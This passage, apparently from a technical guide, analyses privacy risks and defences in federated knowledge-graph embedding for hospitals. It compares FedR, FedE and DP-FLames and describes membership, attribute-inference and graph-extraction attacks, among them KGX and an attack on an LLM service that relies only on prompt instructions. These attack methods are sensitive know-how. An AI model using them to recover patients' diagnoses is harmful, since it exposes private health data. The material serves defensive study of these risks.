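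FedR also gives up part of what the hospitals wanted. In FedE, Hospital 1 learns from Hospital 2's facts about patient 17 because both train the same entity row, whereas in FedR, Hospital 1 only gets a better vector for "diagnosed with". Sharing entity rows lets the hospitals combine their facts about shared patients, but it also leaks those facts.

### What FedR costs and saves

Zhang and colleagues compared FedR with FedE and with clients that trained alone. These are the MRRs with five clients:

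| Graph | Model | Alone | FedE | FedR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDB14 (diseases) | TransE | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.446 |
| | RotatE | 0.419 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| | DistMult | 0.225 | 0.304 | 0.422 |
| | ComplEx | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.429 |
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | TransE | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.252 |
| | RotatE | 0.242 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| | DistMult | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| | ComplEx | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.172 |
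| WN18RR (words) | TransE | 0.066 | 0.136 | 0.086 |
| | RotatE | 0.120 | 0.274 | 0.137 |
| | DistMult | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.135 |
| | ComplEx | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

On the disease graph, the closest to the hospitals' case, FedR scores 0.011 lower than FedE with TransE and 0.019 lower with RotatE. It beats FedE with DistMult and ComplEx, but those models still score below TransE and RotatE. On WN18RR with RotatE, FedR scores half as much as FedE and hardly better than training alone. This is probably because each client has few facts about any one word, so it gains most from the other clients' entity vectors.

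These tests favour FedR because the random split gave nearly every client every relation. FedR may not work when the clients' graphs have few relations in common. For example, a hospital, a pharmacy chain and an insurer might share no relations, which would leave no relation vectors to average.

On DDB14, a client had on average 4,462 entities and 13 relations, so a FedR upload is about 0.3% of the size of a FedE upload. FedR also needed fewer rounds, reaching an MRR of 0.4 with DistMult within 10 rounds, while FedE took 45. Over a whole run, FedR's traffic was about 99.9% lower than FedE's. Three hospitals could easily handle FedE's traffic, but sending fewer numbers also gives an attacker less to study.

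### Masking entity vectors

If the hospitals decide they need to share entity vectors, they can apply FedR's protections to FedE, using a private set union for the entity list and masks on the uploads. The coordinator would then see only the average of each row and how many hospitals contributed to it. It could still subtract averaged rows from one another and look for clusters, but would learn only that some hospital has a link, not which hospital.

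Masks would still not protect the rows of patients who attend only one hospital, and uploading those rows brings no benefit. They also would not stop a partner from subtracting its own share.

A simpler protection is for each hospital to keep its patients' rows private and share only the rows for drugs and diseases. The published attacks need vectors for both the patient and the disease, and this design never shares the patient's. It should help most with general medical knowledge, but would not combine two hospitals' facts about the same patient. The hospitals would have to measure its MRR themselves.

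*ALPPA* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different risk, that the coordinator could steal the finished table. Clients add noise to their vectors before uploading and scramble its order, so the coordinator can read neither the uploads nor the average. The clients then remove the noise exactly, so it does not affect accuracy. An improved version halves the upload. The noise acts as a mask and gives no differential privacy, because every client ends up with the exact average. A hospital that can remove the noise could presumably also help the coordinator remove it.

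### Why ordinary noisy training fails

Each hospital can add noise before uploading, which protects against both the coordinator and the partners. Hu and colleagues applied the obvious method, DP-SGD with each triple treated as a record, to federated knowledge graphs and found that it ruined the models.

The embedding table is so large that noise added to all of it is much longer than the gradient. On FB15k-237, a table with 128 numbers for each of 14,505 entities has about 1.86 million numbers, but a batch of 64 true triples touches at most 128 entities, under 1% of the rows. With the clipping bound of 1.2 that Hu and colleagues used, the 64 clipped gradients add up to a vector no longer than 77. Noise with a multiplier of 1 has a length of about 1,640 if the client adds it to every coordinate, and about 154 if the client adds it only to the 128 rows in use.

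The client can't add noise only to the rows used in the batch, because the choice of rows reveals who is in it. If only the rows for patient 17 and asthma receive noise, an observer can infer the fact that links them.

### How DP-FLames works

Hu and colleagues designed DP-FLames to choose the rows privately. It protects single triples, so its guarantee compares two graphs that have the same entities and relations but differ in one triple. In each local training step, the client does the following:

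1. **Clip.** It draws a random batch of true triples and computes a gradient for each. It clips each gradient as a whole, and for the selection it also clips each entity's row.
2. **Choose how many rows to keep.** It adds up the clipped gradients, sorts the rows by length and looks for the largest drop between neighbours, with some noise in the comparison. If the lengths are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0, the largest drop comes after the third row. For a batch of B triples, the number of rows must lie between B and 2B.
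3. **Test the choice.** If the drop is large enough, adding or removing one triple could not change which rows are on the list. The client checks this with a second noisy comparison. If the check fails, it does not use the batch's true triples to update the entity vectors.
4. **Add noise.** If the check succeeds, the client adds noise to the chosen rows only.

Training also needs false triples. The false triples in FedE contain private heads and relations and update many more rows. DP-FLames uses false triples that contain nothing private, so their gradients need no noise. Entirely random triples train the model poorly because their heads and relations rarely go together, so Hu and colleagues take realistic head-relation pairs from a public dataset. The hospitals could do this for drugs and diseases, but not for patient 17, who is in no public dataset.

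The adaptive version starts with strong noise and reduces it by 5% whenever the MRR on a validation set stops improving. In the tests with TransE and RotatE, it protected better than the fixed-noise version against the malicious client's attack, which peaks early, but worse against the other two attacks, which get stronger just as the noise falls. The validation set has to be public, or the changes in noise can leak information.

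### What the noise costs

The table gives MRRs at ε = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Graph | Model | No noise | Ordinary noisy training | DP-FLames | Adaptive DP-FLames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.319 |
| | RotatE | 0.368 | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.295 |
| | DistMult | 0.314 | 0.007 | 0.234 | 0.276 |
| | ComplEx | 0.301 | 0.007 | 0.264 | 0.287 |
| NELL-995 | TransE | 0.687 | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.469 |
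| | RotatE | 0.730 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.382 |
| | DistMult | 0.412 | 0.000 | 0.198 | 0.375 |
| | ComplEx | 0.369 | 0.000 | 0.334 | 0.362 |

Hu and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for most of the adaptive results but not for TransE and RotatE on NELL-995. On that graph, the share of questions where TransE's first answer was right fell from 62% to 27%. Doubling ε to 32 raised RotatE's MRR only to 0.503.

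They don't compare the private models with a client that trains alone and adds no noise, which is the comparison the hospitals need. On FB15k-237 with TransE, the noise lowered the score by 0.041. Zhang and colleagues tested the same graph and model and found that FedE scored 0.041 higher than training alone. The set-ups differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but the noise could easily cancel the whole benefit of joining the federation.

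### What the drop in attack success means

Hu and colleagues report that DP-FLames reduced the average F1 score of their attacks from 83.1% to 59.4%. The 83.1% equals the average of the ten undefended scores on NELL-995, while the average over both graphs is 81.6%.

The 59.4% is below the 66.7% that an attacker can score without looking at the vectors, so the defended attacks were probably using badly chosen thresholds. The result still suggests that the noise made these three attacks useless by this measure. It doesn't show whether an attacker could still identify a few triples with near certainty, or what an attack designed for DP-FLames could do. The proof is supposed to cover those cases.

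### Does the proof cover the algorithm?

Even if the proof is right, ε = 16 is a weak guarantee. Since e¹⁶ is about 8.9 million, the formula limits an attacker only at false-positive rates below about one in 8.9 million. The guarantee also applies to one triple at a time. Adding ε across triples gives 480 for a patient with 30 triples and 32 for a diagnosis that two hospitals both recorded. The guarantee doesn't hide which patients are in the table.

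A more serious problem is that, in the published algorithm, each client updates the relation vectors with the ordinary gradient of its true triples, without clipping or noise. The relation vectors stay at the hospital, but the next gradient for the entity vectors depends on them, and the client uploads the entity vectors.

The proof assumes that one triple can change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most the clipping bound, 1.2. But if Hospital 2's graph contains (patient 17, diagnosed with, asthma), training on that triple shifts the vector for "diagnosed with", which then slightly alters the gradient of every other diagnosis in later batches. With 64 diagnoses in a batch, the worst possible change in the sum is far more than 1.2. The stated ε therefore does not follow from the proof, although this is not an attack, because the real change would usually be small.

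The false triples could leak information more directly. A row updated only by false triples receives no noise, and its change depends on the exact relation vector. A coordinator that knows the public dataset could use these changes to estimate the relation vectors, which the clients trained on private facts without noise.

The client could repair this by clipping the relation gradient together with the entity gradient and adding noise to the whole relation table. This would probably take little extra computation, because the table has only 237 rows on FB15k-237. Hu and colleagues did not test this version, so the accuracy figures above would not apply to it.

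Two other details in the published description need checking:

- **The selection test.** With the published settings, it should almost never succeed. One triple can add at most 0.8 to a row's length, and in a batch of 64 triples, the 64th-longest row can contain at most two triples. The drop is therefore at most 1.6. The test subtracts a safety margin of at least 3.8 and requires the result to exceed 0.8. The noise would have to make up the difference, which happens about once in 14,000 batches at best. The entity vectors would then learn almost nothing from true triples, so the code that produced the results probably differs from the description.
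- **The cost per step.** The loss from Gaussian noise normally falls with the square of the noise multiplier σ, but the published formula divides by σ alone. The two agree at σ = 1, where training starts. If the adaptive version reduced σ to 0.5, the published formula would give half the real loss. This may be a misprint.

A hospital that wants to use DP-FLames should obtain the code, count how often the selection test succeeds and recompute ε with a standard library. *Federated Agent Optimization* points out that a formal guarantee and a measured attack advantage are not comparable. The fall in F1 therefore cannot make up for a gap in the proof.

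### Earlier private methods

Hu and colleagues found similar gaps in two earlier methods. *A Framework for Differentially-Private Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Han, Dell'Aglio and colleagues, 2022) applies noisy training to a single organisation's graph. This method also adds noise only to the rows of entities in the batch, without choosing those rows privately, so the positions of the updated rows reveal which entities the batch contained.

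Their framework separates confidential facts from unrestricted ones and protects only the confidential ones, which made the vectors more useful for link prediction and clustering. They tested it on five graphs, two of which they built from the health databases MIMIC-III and eICU. The hospitals could likewise train on (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) without noise and save the privacy budget for patients. They should classify facts by relation rather than by content, because if HIV diagnoses were confidential and fractures were not, the classification itself would reveal something about the patient.

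In *Differentially Private Federated Knowledge Graphs Embedding*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) have pairs of organisations align the vectors of their shared entities and relations without a central server. They use a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network (the generator) transforms one organisation's vectors and another tries to distinguish the results from the partner's real vectors. Their privacy protection comes from PATE-GAN, a method for making private synthetic data, whose generator starts from random numbers, so private information can reach its output only through the noisy training signal. Peng and colleagues instead give their generator vectors trained on the private graph, and Hu and colleagues object that those vectors needed protection too.

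### Distillation and personalised schemes

Most newer schemes aim for accuracy or smaller models, and many still upload entity vectors. *Low-Dimensional Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding via Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's scores, to shorten the vectors rather than to add privacy. The method changes only the training inside each client. It first needs a complete federated run with long vectors to produce the model to imitate, so the coordinator collects uploads from two runs instead of one.

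Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-modal Imputation Diffusion Embedding with Dual-Distillation for Federated Multimodal Knowledge Graph Completion*, use distillation for graphs that also contain pictures and descriptions. Picture and text features stay with the client, but entity vectors still go to the server. They argue that other clients can't infer a relation between two entities because relation vectors stay private and no two clients have the same type of relation, and they leave differential privacy to future work. Their approach makes the relation harder to name, but it doesn't stop a server from finding linked pairs by clustering the differences between entity vectors, as Hu and colleagues did.

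Personalised schemes give each client its own mixture of the other clients' vectors. In *Personalized Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding with Client-Wise Relation Graph* (2024), the server weights the mixture by how closely the clients are related. Ordinary secure aggregation does not support separate mixtures for each client, because the server needs more than a single sum to compute them. A mixture weighted towards Hospital 2 would also reveal more of Hospital 2's vectors to Hospital 1 than a plain average does.

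Some designs share more than FedE. *Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Federated Learning for IoT Services* (2026) describes a server that keeps tables for both entities and relations. The server therefore already has the relation vectors, which it would otherwise need a colluding client to supply. Each client runs the vectors through a local network before scoring them, which may make them harder to exploit but doesn't guarantee protection.

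FedR has nothing to share when partners' relations don't overlap. For such partners, Bappy and Seneviratne (2026), in *FedV-KGQA*, have each organisation upload its entity vectors. The server places these side by side, so it needs each organisation's vectors separately, not just their sum. They acknowledge that this separation is "structural rather than formal" and doesn't limit what a curious server could infer. To test robustness to a noisy connection, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which lowered the MRR from 0.83 to 0.79 on questions about films and from 0.68 to 0.59 on questions about people. Without a clipping bound, this noise gives no value of ε.

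The scheme also prepares a list of possible answers for each entity by combining its direct neighbours from all the organisations. For patient 17, that list would be their diagnoses and drugs. A private set union would hide which organisation supplied each entry, but not the entries themselves.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on any of these newer schemes. The three attacks by Hu and colleagues will probably also work against the schemes that average entity vectors, so the hospitals should try those attacks on any such scheme before adopting it.

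### Choosing a design for the hospitals

FedR with masks is the sensible default for the three hospitals. It reduces accuracy only slightly on the disease graph, and each hospital keeps its patients' vectors on site. The other rows are for cases where FedR with masks does not meet their needs.

| Situation | What to do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals want better predictions in general | Use FedR with TransE or RotatE, a private set union and masks. Leave out rare relations. | The list of relations, and relation vectors that partners can partly separate |
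| They want to combine facts about patients they share | Don't use unprotected FedE. Link those patients' records under a legal agreement that covers disclosure. | The linked records, to the hospitals involved |
| The partners record different kinds of facts | Share masked vectors for drugs and diseases only, and keep patients' vectors at home. | General patterns in each partner's data |
| They trust one another but not the coordinator | Mask the uploads, and hide the average too if the table is valuable. | Everything a partner can subtract, and more if one colludes |
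| A regulator requires a formal guarantee | Add noise to entity and relation gradients, and clip all of a patient's triples together. Compare the MRR with training alone. | Which patients are in the table, if patients' vectors leave the hospital |
| FedE is already running | Stop uploading patients' vectors, and run the attacks on the stored uploads. | Everything the coordinator and partners have already received |

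## Checking what the finished embeddings and their predictions reveal

Suppose that after the hospitals finish training, a university asks for the trained vectors, a company wants its prescribing app to query the model, and a research group wants the graph without the diagnoses. None of them took part in training or saw any of the uploads.

### Stored facts and predicted facts

An outsider can learn a patient's diagnosis from the model in two ways. If Hospital 2's graph contains (patient 17, diagnosed with, type 2 diabetes), training has raised that triple's score, and the outsider may notice that it is unusually high. The model can also give the diagnosis a high score even when no hospital has recorded it, because the purpose of link prediction is to fill such gaps. If patient 17 takes metformin and has regular eye checks, training places the patient near people with diabetes, which raises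 the score for that diagnosis.

Either leak can harm the patient, but the hospitals need a different defence against each. Deleting the diagnosis before training protects a stored fact but does little about a predicted one, because the model predicts it from the patient's other facts.

### Membership attacks on finished embeddings

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Knowledge Graphs*, attacked finished models that return only a triple's score or a true-or-false verdict. They trained each target model on a quarter of a graph, held out another quarter as non-members, and gave the attacker the other half. The accuracies below are averages over four score functions, on tests where half the triples were members.

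| Attack | What the attacker does | FB15k-237 | DDB14 (diseases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Trains a shadow model on similar data, learns which scores its training triples get, and applies that to the target's scores | 82% | 97% |
| Loss | Computes each triple's loss from its score and accuses those below the average | 77% | 94% |
| Correctness | Accuses every true triple that the model accepts as true | 59% | 65% |

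An outsider with the vectors can compute any score and so run all three attacks without asking anyone.

The non-members in this test were true facts, so the high accuracies show that the models memorised their training triples. The accuracies probably overstate the risk for a larger graph, because a quarter of DDB14 is only about 16,700 triples and the attacks worked better on models that overfitted. Against TransE on DDB14, the transfer attack wrongly classified about 3% of non-members as members. If only 1% of an attacker's candidates were members, the attack's precision would fall from 97% to 22%.

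Hiding the training data or the type of model is weak protection. Transfer attacks on ComplEx were at least 74% accurate even when the shadow model was trained on an unrelated graph. Transfer attacks failed when the shadow model's loss was very different from the target's. For example, a DistMult shadow model did no better than guessing against TransH. But an attacker can try several types of shadow model.

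The correctness attack did poorly because the models could predict true triples outside their training data. On DDB14, TransE classified about 72% of unseen true triples as true, so the attack wrongly labelled them as training data. If such a triple described a patient's diagnosis, the attacker could still learn that diagnosis.

### Guessing a trait from recommendations

A service can reveal a user's trait even if it blocks direct queries about that trait. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, trained a RotatE model to recommend films, then used a second, smaller RotatE model to guess the gender of 10% of users from their recommended films alone. The attacker knew the gender of the other 90%.

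As a defence, Hayder replaced some recommendations with random films. Quality is the total of the model's scores for the list, compared with the original list. These are the results for lists of five on Yahoo Movies, which has about 7,000 users:

| List | Gender guessed correctly | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Five recommended films | 70% | 1.00 |
| Three recommended, two random | 67% | 0.74 |
| Two recommended, three random | 65% | 0.61 |
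| One recommended, four random | 61% | 0.47 |
| Five random films | 52% | 0.32 |

Replacing four of the five films only halved the attacker's advantage over random lists, but it removed more than three quarters of the real list's advantage in quality over a random one. On MovieLens, a smaller dataset, the attacker was right 63% of the time with five films and 71% with ten.

This preliminary work covers one trait and one kind of attack, and it doesn't report how often an attacker would be right by always guessing the more common gender. A list of drugs would probably reveal far more than a list of films. If the prescribing app suggests antiretroviral drugs for a patient, anyone who sees the list can guess the diagnosis.

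### Copying a private graph through a reasoning service

Some services answer questions that require following several links in a knowledge graph. The owner might train on the whole graph but remove private entities from the answers. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (Xi, 2025) showed that an attacker can still map the hidden part of the graph.

Suppose the hospitals' service never names a disease. An attacker asks which drugs treat a condition that patient 17 has, and the service returns metformin with high confidence. The attacker now knows that a hidden disease links patient 17 to metformin. Xi's attack, KGX, generates many such questions, sets the confidence threshold using paths the attacker already knows, and merges paths that seem to pass through the same hidden entity. Where possible, it checks each merger with another question.

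The attacker started with half of the public facts and spent half of the queries on learning more of them.

| Graph | Hidden part | Hidden facts | Queries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Vulnerabilities | 113,749 | 500,000 | 82% | 90% |
| UMLS (medical terms) | Genes | 638,616 | 1,000,000 | 86% | 69% |
| YAGO (general facts) | Therapies | 116,458 | 500,000 | 89% | 65% |
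| Google's Knowledge Graph | Medical topics | 1,122,663 | 1,000,000 | 85% | 61% |

Xi chose Google's medical topics as the part to hide, although Google had not marked them as private. Xi built the reference copy by querying Google's service.

The attack recovers the structure of the hidden part but not its names, and the scoring counts a fact as recovered if its connections match. In a hospital graph, the names might be easy to add, since an unnamed disease treated with metformin is probably type 2 diabetes.

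Xi also tested some defences. Hiding the confidence scores and shuffling the answers hardly helped, because the attacker could ask each question in both directions. On the cybersecurity graph, when the service returned seven or more answers per question, the attack's recall stayed close to 100% and its precision at about 74%. Returning only one answer worked, but would often leave out the right one. Adding enough noise to the scores to stop the attack reduced the service's own MRR on that graph to 0.2 or less.

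Leaving the private part out of training would be safer, but it can make predictions less accurate. On UMLS, including it raised the MRR by more than 50% even on questions about public entities.

Newer services use a language model to answer questions from a private graph. *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* (2026) studies an attacker who uses such a service as an ordinary user and knows only the field and the target entity's name. The provider in this study relies on prompt instructions to protect the graph. The hospitals shouldn't treat such instructions as access control.

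### Inferring the links an owner deleted

The research group wants the graph without the diagnoses, but the remaining links can give them away. Harrouche, Alborch and Önen (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, published all of a graph except 80% of the triples of a chosen relation. Their attacker sees no names, vectors or model, only the pattern of links, and proceeds in three stages:

1. **Link inference.** Does this patient have a hidden diagnosis at all? A classifier decides from the number of links the patient has and how many kinds of relation they use. The area under its precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, was about 0.9 on all three test graphs.
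2. **Triple inference.** Which diagnosis is it? A second classifier ranks the possible tails by how well their surroundings fit the patient's. The best MRR was 0.80.
3. **Graph reconstruction.** The attacker finds the 120 entities whose surroundings look most similar and lets their known facts vote on the hidden ones. The area under the curve was between 0.48 and 0.59, and it was highest on a health graph with about a million entities.

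Harrouche and colleagues describe link inference scores of 48% to 56% as close to random guessing, which suggests that about half of their test candidates had the hidden link. Precision would be lower for a rare diagnosis, because fewer candidates would have the link.

Patients with common diagnoses may be easier targets here than patients with rare ones. When Bouguerra and colleagues hid films' genres, their attack ranked a correct genre first for 92% of films in the most popular genres and 43% of those in the least popular.

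Harrouche and colleagues tried three defences. Giving the entities in each group of at least 25 the same number of links left the link inference score between 73% and 83%. Randomly replacing published links protected well only when it replaced so many that link prediction kept about a tenth of its original MRR. Their own method, Chameleon, changes the links that reveal the most. Changing 20% of links lowered the link inference score to between 54% and 68%, and link prediction kept 45% to 65% of its MRR. They did not test Chameleon against an adaptive attack.

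### Why differential privacy limits one leak and not the other

Differential privacy limits how much including a fact in the training data can help an attacker infer it. If an attacker has probability b of correctly naming a patient's diagnosis using a model trained without that diagnosis, the probability is at most e^ε · b + δ when the diagnosis is in the training data. The same limit applies to membership inference.

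At ε = 1, storing a rare diagnosis can raise an attacker's chance of guessing it from 1% to at most 2.7%, as in the earlier table of limits, which is real protection for a stored fact. But if the other facts about patient 17 already let the attacker guess diabetes correctly 90% of the time, the attacker can still do so while the guarantee holds, and adding the diagnosis can raise that to at most 96%.

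Protecting all of a patient's triples together would help more, because patient 17's row could then reveal little about the metformin or the eye checks. But the row would also help little in predicting anything about patient 17. An outsider who knows about the metformin from elsewhere could still apply the general rule.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022) measured how much a trained classifier adds to what an attacker could guess without it in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* Attackers tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. The table gives the share who were Hispanic among the 100 patients each attacker was most confident about.

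| Similar records the attacker has | No model | The model's predictions | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model helped the attacker most when the attacker knew little about the population. Differentially private training did not remove this risk, because the weights revealed population patterns that do not depend on any one record.

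Researchers disagree about whether to call this a privacy violation. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) argue that applying a general pattern to one person, as in the earlier example of the smokers, does not violate that person's privacy, because otherwise scientific research would count as a privacy attack. Jayaraman and Evans count it as a risk if a model makes guesses about individuals more accurate, whether or not those people were in the data. Both positions are reasonable, but the hospitals have a duty to protect patients as well as data, and a correct guess that reaches an employer does a patient the same harm whatever its source.

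In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) derive limits on an attacker's success that depend on a baseline risk. Anyone who quotes such a limit should also state the baseline, because a low baseline makes a release look safer than it is.

Differential privacy can also fail to protect stored facts if it treats each triple separately. *Onto-DP* (Hayder, Boiret and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital graph with a rule that a doctor's patients belong to the doctor's department. If a doctor with two patients moves to oncology, three triples change and the number of oncology patients rises by two. A system that compares only complete graphs differing in one triple misses this case, so it calculates that one triple cannot change the count, adds no noise and publishes the exact number.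 An attacker who knows everything except the doctor's department can then work it out. *Onto-DP* instead treats a fact and everything that follows from it as one unit.

### Release checks for the hospitals

The hospitals should decide separately what each recipient gets.

| Recipient | What to release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University | Vectors for drugs, diseases and relations, but not for patients | The hospitals can't recall vectors, and the holder can test millions of triples offline. |
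| Prescribing app | A few ranked answers without scores, only to clinicians treating that patient | A ranked list can reveal a diagnosis even if the app never names one. |
| Research group | General medical facts. Patients' links only under a legal agreement. | The remaining links can reveal the deleted ones. |

With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 500 days to send the 500,000 queries that Xi's attack used on the smaller graphs. Ten accounts working together would need only 50 days, so the limit should apply to the whole organisation. Query limits do not protect a particular patient, because one ranked answer may be enough to expose them, so protecting that patient requires a rule about who may ask about whom.

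If the hospitals delete "diagnosed with" but keep "prescribed" and "attends clinic", an attacker may still be able to infer diagnoses. The hospitals can find the most revealing relations by deleting them one at a time and rerunning the link and triple inference attacks.

For the test before release, Hospital 3 can reuse its simulated federation, which kept a random tenth of the true diagnoses and prescriptions out of training.

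1. Give the tester exactly what the recipient would get, plus any public medical data the recipient could find.
2. For stored facts, run the transfer and loss attacks to separate the facts used in training from the removed ones. Report the results at the same low false-positive rates as in the earlier tests.
3. For predicted facts, count how often the model ranks a removed diagnosis first. Compare this with always guessing the most common diagnosis, and with a tester who has only the public data.
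4. Repeat both tests for every new version, because a recipient can compare it with the old one.

If the attacks in step 2 succeed, the hospitals should reduce overfitting or train with differential privacy before releasing anything. If the model does much better than both comparisons in step 3, adding noise for each triple will not solve the problem, so the hospitals should withhold the patients' vectors or allow fewer people to ask about them.
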